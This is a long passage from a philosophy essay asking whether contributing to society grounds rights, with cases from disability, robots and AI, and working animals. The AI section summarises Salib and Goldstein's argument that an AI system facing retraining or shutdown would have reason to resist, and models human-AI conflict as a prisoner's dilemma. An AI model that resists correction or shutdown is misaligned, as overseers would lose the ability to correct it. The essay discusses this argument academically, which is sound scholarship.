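Silvers and Francis (2005) argue in *Justice through Trust* that the problem starts when philosophers picture the social contract as a bargain. Bargainers need something to offer and the skill to hold out for good terms, but a person can trust without either. Silvers and Francis follow the philosopher Annette Baier, who holds that trusting people means accepting their power over something you care about, confident that they won't use it to do harm. They say that Sesha can clearly do this and can withdraw her trust from people who turn out not to deserve it.

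They then argue that such trust benefits everyone:

1. People cooperate more readily when they believe that others will keep their commitments.
2. A good way to find out whether people will do so is to see how they treat someone who can neither reward nor punish them.
3. So when carers honour the trust of a severely disabled person, they give the rest of society a reason to trust one another.

The disabled person need not repay the carers directly. Silvers and Francis call this indirect reciprocity, in which people help one another without expecting a return from the person they helped. Institutions can also weaken this reciprocity. American sheltered workshops, which employed disabled people separately and paid them much less than ordinary workplaces did, reduced disabled people's confidence in the labour system and made employers less inclined to honour commitments to them.

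This proposal is better than counting neediness as a contribution, because the disabled person takes an active part by giving or withholding trust. It still does not cover everyone. Silvers and Francis accept that people in deep comas or persistent vegetative states presumably cannot trust.

Beaudry considers Silvers and Francis's argument the best contractarian case for including people with severe intellectual disabilities, but suspects that it relies on two senses of "trust". I may trust a greedy supplier to deliver on time because I know he wants to be paid. That kind of trust is only a prediction, and it may be all that stable cooperation needs. A disabled woman who trusts her carer relies on the carer's concern for her interests. Silvers and Francis have to show that fostering this second kind of trust also produces the first, and a society of reliable but selfish traders might do well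 enough without the second kind.

Even if the two kinds of trust go together, the benefit to society cannot be what makes cruelty wrong. Suppose a nurse hurts a resident who has no way of telling anyone, and nobody ever finds out. Public confidence does not fall. Silvers and Francis could say that the nurse has betrayed the resident's trust, which is true and makes the act worse. But hurting a resident who had arrived that morning and did not yet trust anybody would wrong that resident too.

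### Redesigning the work

Buchanan's point that how work is organised affects who can contribute applies to cities as well as farms. A wheelchair user may be unable to reach any workplace in a city without ramps and lifts, but could hold a job in a city that has them. Stark therefore distinguishes this relative inability from absolute inability, which remains even when a society is committed to accommodating people and uses the best technology it has. Stark adds that what counts as contributing is also largely conventional. For example, some legal systems might regard an unconscious person as contributing through the acts of a trustee.

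In the earlier example of the three farmers, A and B grow 30 units together, while C can add only 1 and needs 4 to live. Now suppose that A and B widen the paths and raise the planting beds, which uses up the equivalent of 2 units a season, and that C can then add 7. That leaves 35 units, and after C has eaten, A and B have 31, which is 1 more than they would have without C. C's net contribution has risen from −3 to 1, although C's body and mind have not changed.

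This helps the defender of contribution, because fewer people are permanently unable to contribute than we might suppose. But it also gives another reason to deny that basic rights require a net contribution. If they did, A and B could raise the beds and so give C a right not to be tortured, then take that right away by lowering the beds again.

A and B gain from the redesign only if C can add more than 6 units, and if C would add less, they are better off without the new beds or C. Aas offers a reason for including C that does not depend on their gaining from it. According to DeVidi and colleagues, he holds that when people could have understood and taken part in simpler arrangements, their inability to contribute is something the rest of us have imposed on them. We therefore cannot use it to justify excluding them. Aas is thinking of rules that are too complicated for some people to follow,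 but the same reasoning applies to a farm. C can fairly complain of being excluded on this ground, even before contributing anything.

How far people must redesign their society is a harder question. Buchanan himself later emphasised the burdens of changing a scheme of cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and his co-authors in 2000 compared full inclusion of people with cognitive disabilities to a family that plays only card games its young child can understand, such as Go Fish. The adults will get bored, and Buchanan and his co-authors thought a society that changed itself in this way would be "dumbed down".

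The encyclopedia replies that not everyone has to play every game, and nobody has time to master them all. A family can play some games together, adapt others so that they stay interesting, and leave a few to the people who enjoy them. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies this to the law, which could match the standard of competence to the complexity of each task, so that someone might be able to sign a phone contract but not a mortgage. Buchanan himself had suggested such standards with Dan Brock in 1990.

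This reply seems right to me about C, but it doesn't cover someone who could not contribute under any design. Aas leaves open what we owe to such people. The card-game comparison at least does not suggest that they have no basic rights, since nobody thinks we may hit a child who can't follow bridge.

### Making only some claims depend on cooperation

The third strategy is to accept that some people will never contribute, and to ask which of their claims this affects. Stark says that a theory of distributive justice has two tasks: to provide for people who cannot help produce what they need, and to compensate those who do help produce it. In Stark's reading, Rawls's principles for sharing wealth cover only the second task, and a complete theory would need further principles for the first.

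The two tasks address different fears. People who work together may fear that the others will exploit them, so they need what Stark calls an anti-exploitation principle: if someone helps to produce the benefits of cooperation, the others owe that person a share. Stark deliberately says "if" and not "only if". People who cannot cooperate are more likely to fear neglect and loss of standing, so they need principles that meet their needs in a way that preserves their self-respect. In the raised-beds example, C could claim food on the basis of need and also a fair return for the 7 units.

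Kittay wants a single set of principles for everyone, because dependency is too central to human life for a theory to add it later. Stark replies that one set of principles may not be acceptable both to people who can work and to people who cannot. Workers could reasonably object to principles that took no account of who did the work, and people who cannot work could reasonably object to principles that rewarded only work. Stark concedes that Rawls's procedure has a similar fault. Representatives of those who can cooperate choose the basic institutions of society, and the people who cannot cooperate have to live under those institutions but might not find them acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stark's remedy is to include people with disabilities at the next stage, when the parties choose a constitution.

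Separate principles could still lead to second-class treatment. Beaudry objects that contract theorists who make a special case of people with severe intellectual disabilities admit that their theory cannot justify a robust moral status for these people. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Gauthier, hopes to derive all of morality from a contract. It is less serious for someone who thinks that basic rights do not come from a contract and who uses cooperation only to settle how people should divide what they have produced. On that view, the two women in the care home have the same right not to be hurt and the same claim to care. If pensions are a return for past work, the driver also has a claim to a pension, and nobody wrongs the other woman by not paying her the same.

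## Is contribution sufficient? Useful robots and AI systems

A driverless harvester brings in the wheat for a valley. It works through the night, wastes less grain than a human crew, and saves the farmers more each year than it costs them. Suppose it has no experiences, so nothing can be good or bad for it. When it wears out, the farmers sell it for scrap.

Few people would say that the farmers had wronged the harvester. This gives a short argument against the claim that contribution is sufficient for rights:

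1. The harvester makes a large net contribution to human society.
2. It has no rights.
3. So a thing can make a large net contribution without having any rights.

A defender of contribution could reply that the harvester does not really contribute, or that contribution gives rights only to things that also have interests, agency or a social role. Either reply is more promising than insisting that the harvester does have rights, because it is hard to say what those rights would protect. The harvester cannot be hurt and wants nothing, so it would have no use for wages or a right not to be tortured.

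### Whose contribution is it?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would credit the valley's harvest to the farmers and engineers. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010), she argues that a tool's operator is ordinarily at fault for any damage it does, and also gets the credit for any benefit. She counts robots as tools because humans determine their goals, either directly or by deciding how they learn.

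Bryson uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own, not people whom others own. She thinks such servants are useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, but that treating them as persons wastes human time and attention and lets institutions escape responsibility. If a train skips its stop at an unstaffed station, no one is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi.

Bryson's account of credit fits the harvester well, but ownership and design can't fully explain who gets credit. Plantation owners owned the people who picked their cotton, but the picking was still the slaves' work. Parents and teachers shape a child's goals, but she gets credit for what she does with them as an adult. Bryson also holds that it would be wrong to build robots to which we owed personhood. If we could owe personhood to a robot we had designed and owned, the obligation must depend on something about the robot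 itself.

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, think that calling a robot a slave already grants it too much, because only a being that people can dehumanise can be a slave. They compare technology to a blind person's cane, which extends the person's body and is not a separate party with its own claims. They accept the label "anthropocentric", although they believe that animals, unlike robots, can have rights. They also think the debate about robot rights distracts from the harm that AI systems do to disadvantaged humans.

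To explain what is wrong with abusing a lifelike robot, Birhane and van Dijk turn to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Participants believed they were giving a man painful electric shocks, but he was an actor and received none. Some went home shaking, and one checked the death notices in case he had killed the man. They had good reason to be troubled by what they had been willing to do, even though the actor was not shocked. Birhane and van Dijk argue that people who abuse a robot may similarly make themselves worse without doing the robot any injustice.

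The comparison works only if the robot, like the actor, isn't in pain. Birhane and van Dijk doubt that anyone will ever build a machine with humanlike lived experience. If somebody did, its screams would express real pain and the comparison would fail, whether or not the machine was useful.

### Interests

In *Robots with Moral Status?*, DeGrazia (2022) explains what the harvester lacks. On his analysis, a being has moral status if and only if it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how to treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. Having needs is not enough for moral status. A car needs oil to run and a painting needs protection from vandals to stay beautiful, but neither cares what happens to it, so we can do nothing for its sake.

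DeGrazia concludes that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for moral status. He counts satisfaction, frustration and any other form of caring as sentience, along with physical pleasure and pain. In his example, a robot with no bodily sensations would have moral status because it cares about getting a boy to school on time and is frustrated when it gets him there late.

If the harvester cared about wheat in this way, it would have moral status before it had cut anything, and would keep that status even in a year when hail destroyed the crop. A clumsier machine with the same feelings would have the same status. DeGrazia distinguishes moral status from rights, and finds it promising to reserve rights for persons who think of their lives as a kind of story. But thinking of one's life this way is a further mental capacity, which a machine would not acquire by harvesting more wheat.

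It may be very hard to tell whether a machine has feelings. Scientists who study pain in crabs can compare the crabs' nervous systems with ours and ask how pain helps an animal survive. Robots did not evolve, and they have no nervous systems unless engineers build in living tissue. DeGrazia also worries that the advances that make robots better at their jobs might eventually give them interests, and that using them could then amount to exploitation or even slavery. Robots could therefore gain moral status as they became more useful, although their usefulness would not be the source of that status.

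### Agency and social roles

Perhaps the harvester lacks rights because it has no aims of its own, and an AI system that chose to help us would be different. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks and can carry out long plans in pursuit of high-level goals. This definition does not require the systems to be conscious.

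The will theory ties rights to control over another's duty, so such a system might hold rights without feeling anything. If a firm owed it computing time under a contract, the system could demand the time or waive it. A will theorist might have to count an unfeeling machine as a right-holder while excluding a baby, and many people would take this as a further reason to reject the theory.

Even if agency is enough for rights, contribution adds nothing to the case for them. An AI system that makes brilliant plans to count the grains of sand on a beach has as much agency as one that plans how to cure cancer. Agency without feeling is also probably not enough. A chess program pursues a win in some sense, but closing it halfway through a game doesn't seem bad for it.

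Gunkel thinks a robot's social role can determine its standing. This criterion doesn't exclude the harvester, since the whole valley plans its year around the machine, and a scarecrow has a role too. We could also require a thing to understand its role, but that is a form of agency. Or we could require people to be attached to it, as the soldiers who buried Boomer were to him.

### Boomer

Boomer was a remote-controlled robot that weighed a little over 30 pounds. González writes in *Requiem for a War Robot* (2022) that it found and disarmed hidden explosives in Iraq until a roadside bomb blew it apart. Soldiers and Marines at Camp Taji gathered around an open grave while a bugler played "Taps", and somebody fired a 21-gun salute. The troops had awarded Boomer a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart in 2013.

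This story is well known, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers robots share a bond researcher says* quotes a Reddit comment that describes the same honours. The commenter had only worked with the soldiers involved, and doesn't name the robot. The commenter also says some people got upset about the ceremony.

If the story is true, the soldiers may have been honouring Boomer's service. The Bronze Star recognises what a soldier has done, and Boomer probably saved lives. But human operators steered the robot, so on Bryson's account the medal should have gone to them. Service also doesn't explain why other useful robots weren't honoured. A Marine told González about a robot that his team hated because it kept swerving into ditches beside suspected bombs. The team deliberately drove it over a bomb's pressure plate and blew it to pieces. Its last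 trip presumably removed a danger, as Boomer's work had, but the team held no funeral.

Attachment explains the difference better. Another unit drew tattoos in marker pen on a robot that had survived many explosions, and when a bomb destroyed it, each member reportedly took home a tattooed part. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 bomb-disposal personnel. According to The Christian Science Monitor, they named robots after wives and girlfriends and felt a loss when one didn't come back, but they were still entirely willing to send the robots into minefields. People who thought a robot had a right not to be destroyed would surely have hesitated.

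The most likely explanation is that Boomer's service made the soldiers fond of it, so they grieved when they lost it. The funeral let them express that grief, and perhaps also their relief that the bomb had not killed one of them. None of this shows that they owed Boomer anything.

Boomer's lack of experience may count against it even though a dead soldier can't enjoy a funeral either. The soldier once had wishes, perhaps including a wish to be remembered, and we may owe it to him to respect them now, whereas Boomer never wished for anything.

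### Irreplaceable robots

Liu and Wang propose judging a social robot by how irreplaceable it is in a network of social relations. They would assess how deeply people's interactions involve the robot, how much people depend on what it does, and how strong their emotional connection to it is.

Imagine a robot in a care home that reminds residents to take their medicine, keeps track of who likes to sleep late, and plays cards with a widower every evening. It does well on all three measures. Then the manufacturer releases a better model and copies the old robot's records onto it. The home no longer depends on the old robot, and most of the residents' routines carry on with the new one. If moral status depends on irreplaceability, the manufacturer has lowered the old robot's status by building a replacement, although the old robot itself has not changed.

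The widower may still want the old robot, and his affection might preserve some of its standing. But that standing would disappear if he came to prefer the new robot. Liu and Wang could instead say that the relation continues because the new robot remembers every card game. But then only the relation has to continue, so the home could scrap the old robot without losing anything that matters on this view.

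When a care home replaces a night nurse with a better one, the first nurse may lose her job and the residents' affection, but she keeps all her basic rights. We usually call people irreplaceable because they already matter for their own sake, so no substitute could make up for their loss. But a thing doesn't matter for its own sake just because it has no substitute. Everyone in a village may depend on its only water pump, but the villagers owe the pump nothing. The care home does have a reason to keep an irreplaceable old robot, but the reason is that losing it would upset the widower.

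### What people reward

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,163 participants in the United States. Each participant saw 13 pairs of artificial beings and chose the one in each pair that it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven of eleven possible features, at random levels, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the probability that participants would choose a being.

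| Feature of the artificial being | Change in the probability of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | +22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | +17.6 |
| Has a human-like body, compared with no body | +15.9 |
| Acts autonomously | +10.6 |
| Works for a business, compared with being a companion | −9.9 |

Where the table gives no comparison, the figure compares a being that has the feature "to a great extent" with one that does not have it at all. Cooperation, the feature closest to contribution, made a substantial difference. But participants were less concerned about a being that worked for a business than about a companion, which suggests that they cared more about friendliness than economic service. Ladak and colleagues suspect that people see AI as a threat, and so give it moral consideration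 only if it means well. The sample did not represent the whole American population, and the choices were hypothetical.

Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, came closer to testing whether valuable output raises a machine's standing. In their first experiment, 140 participants priced ten AI-generated pictures either before or after rating the mind of the system that made them. Seeing the pictures first did not significantly change how much general agency or capacity for experience they attributed to the system.

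In a second experiment, with 263 participants, the researchers showed some people other people's valuations of the pictures, after tripling the figures. These participants raised their own valuations but did not give the system significantly more moral status. Across all groups, ratings of moral status averaged 1.17 on a scale from 0 to 4. People who saw the inflated valuations rated the system's agency at 1.31, lower than the 1.86 from people who rated it before seeing any pictures. Lima and colleagues warn that pricing pictures may be too weak an interaction to test the relationalist view.

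More recently, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reported four experiments with 2,702 participants, in which an AI was described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient raised moral consideration for it more than describing it as autonomous did, while describing it as autonomous had the larger effect on how threatening it seemed.

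People who accept that a machine has experiences may still not want to give it rights. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and asked them to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience. About 48% agreed that people should care for it and protect it as they do their pets, but only 29% agreed that it should have some civil and political rights, while 49% disagreed.

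Ladak and colleagues deliberately described behaviour, such as expressing emotions, so that participants could infer feelings from it if they thought a machine could have them. Those who chose to spare the emotional robot may have believed it could suffer. This possibility weakens the claim in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) that the results directly support its relational framework because the public already judges AI by relational and behavioural cues rather than by verified consciousness.

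Even a perfect survey would only describe people's attitudes. Most people might think it worse to hurt a panda than a rat, but that wouldn't show that the rat suffers less or has a weaker claim. Likewise, results that favour DeGrazia, such as people caring most about machines that seem sentient, wouldn't show that sentience is what gives a machine moral status. Ladak and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza that designers should make AI systems evoke reactions that fit their true moral status. This advice makes sense only if people's reactions can be mistaken.

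### Legal rights for human benefit

A legislature could have a good reason to give AI systems rights even if nothing is good or bad for them. Salib and Goldstein argue that AGIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims for wrongful harm, because these rights would make humans safer.

Under present law, AI companies would own such systems and would have reason to switch off or retrain any whose goals differed from the company's. A capable system would then have reason to resist, and humans would have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

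For example, suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other keeps the peace (4 rather than 3) or attacks (1 rather than 0). So both attack, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

Now suppose years of trade raise the value of peace to 8 for each side. A side that attacks a peaceful partner still gets only 4, so it does better by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same. It should still attack if it expects an attack, so trade makes peace stable without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein likewise say these rights are not a cure-all.

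They have in mind ordinary bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. An AI system has little reason to rely on a bargain it can't enforce. They think rights designed for an AI's wellbeing, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, would do less to keep the peace, because humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring them and because such rights help one side roughly as much as they harm the other. In a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that the law already gives contract and property rights to corporations and nation-states.

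This may be a good argument for changing the law, but it does not show that humans owe anything to AI systems, because it appeals to human safety. If contract rights made conflict more likely, the argument would count against granting them. Courts similarly enforce a company's contracts because doing so is useful to people. When someone cheats the company, its owners and employees may have a moral complaint, but few would say that the company itself has one.

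The argument also bases rights on what their holders can do for us or to us. It supports rights for a powerful system that feels nothing, but not for a weak one that suffers and has nothing to trade, which would be in the same position as Hume's powerless creatures. Salib and Goldstein think that people who worry about AI suffering should support their proposal, since it may protect AI systems better than wellbeing rights would. That protection would be welcome, but the case for the law does not depend on it.

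Suppose the law changes so that AI systems can make contracts, and one gives a hospital the cancer cure in return for a year of computing power. The hospital then has a legal duty to provide the computing power. It also has a moral reason to do so, because patients will suffer if AI systems stop making such deals with hospitals. But breaking the contract would wrong the system only if the system is the kind of thing that can be wronged, and neither the cure nor the contract shows whether it is.

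## Can contribution add rights? Domesticated and working animals

A tractor and a pair of oxen can plough the same field, but only the oxen can suffer. If the ability to suffer is enough for basic rights, the oxen have those rights whether or not they work. Their work might still entitle them to more, such as care in old age that an ox that had never worked could not claim.

### Two levels of rights

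The best-known theory that gives some animals more than basic rights comes from *Zoopolis*, a 2011 book by Donaldson and Kymlicka. At its first level, every sentient animal, whether a dog or a wolf, has the same inviolable rights to life and liberty, which forbid people to use it as a means to their own well-being. At the second level, an animal's rights depend on its relation to human society, which Donaldson and Kymlicka describe with three categories borrowed from politics.

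Kymlicka and Donaldson argue that domesticated animals are citizens of the society they live in, while wild animals have sovereignty, meaning a right to their own territory and to run their own lives on it. Pigeons, squirrels and other "liminal" animals live among people without belonging to anyone. Kymlicka and Donaldson call them denizens, who may stay but do not share in the society's schemes of cooperation. On this view, a city would have to count dogs' interests when it plans its parks, let pigeons remain, and stop expanding into forests where wolves live.

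In a review of Donaldson and Kymlicka's *Zoopolis*, Bailey (2013) separates three functions of citizenship: a citizen may live in the country, has interests that count towards the public good, and may help to make the laws. Young children have the first two although they can't vote, and domesticated animals such as dogs could have them too. Donaldson and Kymlicka think that these animals can also share in the third, with the help of people who learn to interpret what the animals want.

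Kymlicka and Donaldson's main argument compares domesticated animals to a human caste. People took these animals' ancestors out of the wild, bred them to need human care, and made them members of society whose purpose was to serve. When a country frees its slaves, justice requires it to make them and their descendants full members of the society that enslaved them, not to send them back to Africa. Domestication also makes membership feasible, because it favours animals that can trust people and cooperate with them at close quarters.

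### Bill and Lou

Kymlicka and Donaldson illustrate the theory with two oxen at Green Mountain College in Vermont. Bill and Lou were born on a local dairy farm, where most male calves die young. Students and farm staff trained them, and the oxen ploughed and did other jobs on the college farm for ten years. In the summer of 2012, Lou stepped in an animal's burrow and injured his leg, and Bill would not work with a new partner. The college decided to slaughter them both and serve them in its dining hall, where they would provide more than a month's supply of hamburger, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Despite Protest, College Plans To Slaughter, Serve Farm's Beloved Oxen*.

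VINE, an animal sanctuary in the same state, offered to keep both oxen for life at no charge. The college refused, and more than 30,000 people signed a petition to save them. Protesters then flooded the region's slaughterhouses with complaints, which delayed the plan. That November a vet put Lou down because his health was failing and winter was coming (Smallheer, 2012, *Lou, half of Green Mountain College’s famous oxen pair, has died*). The college did not use his meat. Kymlicka and Donaldson write that Bill was "signing his death warrant" when he refused a new partner, but the college kept him. It promised that he would "receive care consistent with appropriate livestock practices", according to a copy stored by News Sniffer, a news archive.

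The college at first weighed slaughter against the cost of feeding, sheltering and treating the oxen, according to HuffPost's *Green Mountain College's False Environmentalism*. The sanctuary's offer removed that cost. But the college also argued that, if they lived, Bill and Lou would go on consuming resources and emitting greenhouse gases without replacing a tractor. By this reasoning, the grass they ate was justified while they ploughed but wasted once they stopped. Pattrice Jones of VINE told Vermont Public Radio, in a report carried by New Hampshire Public Radio, that it was repugnant to conserve resources by killing the elderly and disabled once they are no longer useful. The college's reasoning would also justify killing most pet dogs in Vermont, since they eat too and hardly any of them replace a machine.

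Still, the college's staff saw the oxen as more than equipment. The farm kept livestock partly because vegetarian students had wanted those who ate meat, about 70% of the student body, to face where it came from. A student who planned to become a vet said that if she were going to eat a hamburger, she would choose one from animals that had had a great life. If it is permissible to kill healthy cattle for food, it is not obvious why ten years of ploughing would make it wrong to kill these two. And if cattle have a right to life, killing Bill would wrong him no more than killing a calf that had never worked would wrong the calf. Most of the dispute was therefore about basic rights, although the oxen's long service drew people into it.

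Philip Ackerman-Leist, who ran the college's farm project, made a better argument in Common Dreams (2012). He wrote that if a long, close relationship with an animal makes it wrong to slaughter it, farmers should avoid forming such relationships, and the result would be factory farming. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that only relationships protect animals, because a farmer could avoid every duty to an animal by never forming a relationship with it. It does not affect Kymlicka and Donaldson, whose first level protects animals even without such a relationship. But a similar problem could arise for earned rights. If an ox became entitled to an expensive retirement after ten years' work, a farmer would have a reason to sell it after nine, so it would be better for the entitlement to grow from the first day.

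### Membership or service?

Kymlicka and Donaldson say that people brought domesticated animals into society, made them dependent and drew them into shared work. All three were true of Bill and Lou, so we have to look at other animals to see which of these facts matters.

Under the theory, domesticated animals don't have to contribute in order to belong. A family dog that guards nothing and hates company is as much a citizen as any sheepdog, because people bred its ancestors to depend on them. A calf born too lame to pull a plough is a citizen for the same reason. Lou was also still a member after his injury, and under the theory he would receive disability benefits just when the college stopped finding him useful.

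An animal can also contribute to human society without belonging to it. In parts of Africa, wild birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests, and some honey-hunters leave wax for the birds in return. The hunters may well owe them the wax. But nobody bred honeyguides to need people, and they can feed themselves, so on Kymlicka and Donaldson's theory they remain wild animals with no claim to a home or veterinary care.

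Edmundson, in *Do Animals Need Citizenship?*, similarly argues that the theory depends on humans having bred the species so that it can't survive without them. It can't depend on mutual dependence, because all species depend on others in many ways, or on benefit, because domestication has been good for some species and bad for others. Edmundson then asks why we need citizenship at all. If people wronged these animals by breeding them into dependence, people owe them a remedy, and we can say so without first making the animals citizens.

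Edmundson also doubts that living in a country for a long time is enough for citizenship. A Bostonian who has spent years in London and has many British friends has no right to become British, and Edmundson asks why a Boston terrier should have a right to citizenship. One answer is that the Bostonian can go home and can look after himself wherever he lives, while the terrier has no other society and in most places couldn't feed itself if its owners turned it out.

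This answer also avoids a difficulty about old wrongs, because a Doberman's claim need not rest on what people did to its ancestors. Donaldson and Kymlicka doubt that we can compensate today's sperm whales for the killing of their ancestors, and Edmundson sees no reason why Dobermans should be different. But parents do nothing wrong by having a baby, and they still have to feed it, because they brought into the world someone who can't manage alone. Similarly, people who breed or adopt a dog have a relational duty to care for it because it now depends on them, and the dog need not do anything to earn that care.

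### A duty to contribute

Citizens have responsibilities as well as rights, and Kymlicka and Donaldson propose two responsibilities for animals. One is civility. A dog should learn not to bite people or jump up on them, just as wolves learn how to behave in their pack. The other is a possible duty to contribute, under which animals would help in ways that suit their own interests and inclinations. Sheep could graze the grass around solar panels, and sheepdogs could look for any sheep that wandered into danger. San Francisco's airport has hired goats to clear vegetation that might catch fire.

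Kymlicka and Donaldson include work because each member of a cooperative scheme is expected to contribute, and because many social animals seem to enjoy using their skills alongside others. They compare a ban on all animal work to rules that keep disabled people out of jobs for their own protection. So they disagree with abolitionists, the animal advocates who regard any use of animal labour as exploitation.

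People may enforce animals' duties and forget their rights. Animals can't vote, strike or complain in words, and those who interpret their wishes often benefit from misreading them. Green Mountain College described Bill and Lou as members of an "intimate biotic community" and maintained that moving to the sanctuary would be too stressful for them. Kymlicka and Donaldson call this a self-interested projection. An owner could likewise decide that a tired horse wants to finish the field.

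Kymlicka and Donaldson reply that the animals themselves must be able to show which activities they want, if any. Much research on animal welfare takes the purpose of an animal's life as given, for example by asking whether pigs bound for slaughter are less stressed in pens or in stalls. Kymlicka and Donaldson would first ask whether the pigs want anything to do with us. They expect that, if free to leave, most horses would spend less time with people, while many dogs would choose to spend more. They think Bill clearly expressed a preference when he refused to pull with another ox.

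Bailey reports a distinction that makes this test stricter. Animals have micro agency when they can choose within a life that people have designed for them, such as when an ox can pick which side of the yoke to stand on. They have macro agency when they can choose whether to live and work with people at all, and so "vote with their feet". Only macro agency would show whether an ox accepts its job. Suppose the farm leaves the gate open each morning and gives the oxen the same hay whether they come to the yoke or stay in the meadow. If they keep coming, they probably like something about the work, or at least the company.

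This evidence is imperfect. A border collie may be desperate to herd sheep because people bred it to be, and an ox trained from calfhood may come to work out of habit. But a preference can be real whatever caused it, and people's liking for their own work is also shaped by their past. An animal's choice to work when it is free to leave and already fed is much better evidence of what it wants than its owner's opinion.

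This reply leaves little of the duty, however. Edmundson notes that many people will find it incoherent to give a duty to a creature that no one can blame for breaking it, and Kymlicka and Donaldson themselves doubt that animals are culpable. An ox that can stay in the meadow without losing food, shelter or care is free not to work, so "opportunity to contribute" would be a clearer term than "duty". If it would lose any of these by staying, it is working for its keep, and the worry about policing applies again.

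### Companion cats

Cats are a different test of the theory, because they are dependent enough to be citizens but fit the role very awkwardly. In *Companion Cats as Co-Citizens?*, Palmer (2013) shows how hard it is to apply the framework to cats, which live in 36% of Canadian households, but does not think it is unworkable.

Most animal welfare organisations want owners to sterilise cats routinely. No decent state would do this to its human citizens, and Donaldson and Kymlicka accept limits on an animal's reproduction mainly when the limits are for the animal's own good. Palmer finds the medical case too mixed to justify a general policy. Spaying lowers the risk of some tumours, for instance, but sterilised cats are more likely to become obese, and obesity leads to diabetes.

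Donaldson and Kymlicka suggest letting animals have a family before imposing birth control. With cats, the numbers would soon become unmanageable. If every female had one litter of two females and two males, and all the kittens survived, a single cat would have 32 female descendants in the fifth generation alone, and people would have to care for them and their brothers.

Letting cats outdoors creates a conflict between rights. Donaldson and Kymlicka believe that animal citizens have a right to move around freely, but a cat that does so will kill mice and birds, which have basic rights too. They recommend putting bells on cats and supervising them. Palmer cites a small study in which bells cut predation by nearly half, and another in which they protected mammals but not birds. Supervision is difficult because people can't easily follow cats over fences. Keeping cats indoors would save the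 birds but restrict the cats' liberty, and letting cats die out would end a relationship that *Zoopolis* defends.

These difficulties concern what membership includes, not who is a member. A society could decide that citizenship gives cats food, shelter and medical care but not the right to breed without limit. It would have to give reasons that take the cats' interests seriously, and their not working would not be such a reason. A farm cat that catches mice has no stronger claim to have kittens than a cat that does no work.

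### How much should membership count?

Alasdair Cochrane objects to the second level as a whole. In *Cosmozoopolis* (2013), he argues that an animal's rights depend mainly on its interests and capacities, and much less on the group it belongs to. A wolf has as strong an interest in being healthy as a dog does, so both have a right to health care. What that right requires depends on the circumstances. We can't run a clinic for every wolf, but Cochrane thinks we ought to add a chemical to a waterhole if it would save wild animals from a slow and painful death and do no harm. He also suggests that many pets have a weaker claim on public money than wild animals do, because pets have owners who should pay.

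Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, answer that children have parents who are supposed to pay for things, yet nobody would divert children's health care to wolves for that reason. Whether a being has a right to care is a separate question from who should provide it. They also argue that regular health care for wolves would require people to trap them, control their food and train them out of risky habits. Dogs already live under controls of this kind. Donaldson and Kymlicka still accept some duties to wild animals, such as rescuing those injured by roads and buildings.

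In practice the two sides often agree, since both would usually take the dog to the vet but not the wolf. They would disagree if the animals' circumstances were the same. Suppose a vet employed by the town finds a local dog and a passing wild fox in the same trap, with the same injuries, and has time to treat only one. The vet has no reason to prefer either animal if only interests count, but should treat the dog if membership counts. Many people would choose the dog, and could reasonably do so because the town is responsible for animals that can't live without people. But that responsibility only justifies giving the dog priority when help is scarce. It would not excuse leaving the fox in the trap when there was time to treat both.

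Oscar Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, argues that sovereignty does little good for most wild animals, who are outside the community. In a stable population, only one offspring per parent survives to breed on average, so if a pair of fish lays a million eggs, all but about two of the young die first, many by starving or being eaten. Donaldson and Kymlicka would allow people to vaccinate wild animals against an epidemic, but not to alter food chains to prevent mass starvation. Horta points out that they see nothing wrong with domesticated animals depending on people, and asks why it would be bad for wild animals to do so if it saved them from such deaths.

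Some of those million would die as eggs, before they could feel anything, so the amount of suffering is uncertain. Probably no one knows how to rearrange a food chain without making things worse, either. These are practical reasons for leaving wild animals alone, and Horta is right that they would no longer apply if we learned how to help safely. His argument does not count against giving dogs extra rights, only against treating a dog's membership as a reason to ignore a starving deer.

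### Labour rights

So far, domesticated animals' claims have depended little on their work, but some rights make sense only for workers. Kymlicka and Donaldson include a right not to work in unsafe conditions among the rights of citizenship. Cochrane, despite his doubts about membership, supports labour rights for working animals, including rest and safe conditions. The legal scholar Charlotte Blattner argues for a ban on forced animal labour and a right of animals to choose their work freely. Kendra Coulter, who studies animals' work, calls work that is good for both people and animals "humane jobs".

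Such rights could protect working animals where cruelty laws may not. A mine-clearing dog faces dangers that a pet does not, at times and places its handlers choose. Cruelty laws mostly prohibit hurting animals for no good reason, and a handler can nearly always give a reason for one more hour of searching. A limit on working hours would protect the dog even when another hour would be useful. Cochrane's general approach explains why this protection need not depend on membership. A sheepdog and a lapdog have the same interest in not collapsing from exhaustion, but only the sheepdog does work that makes a limit on hours necessary.

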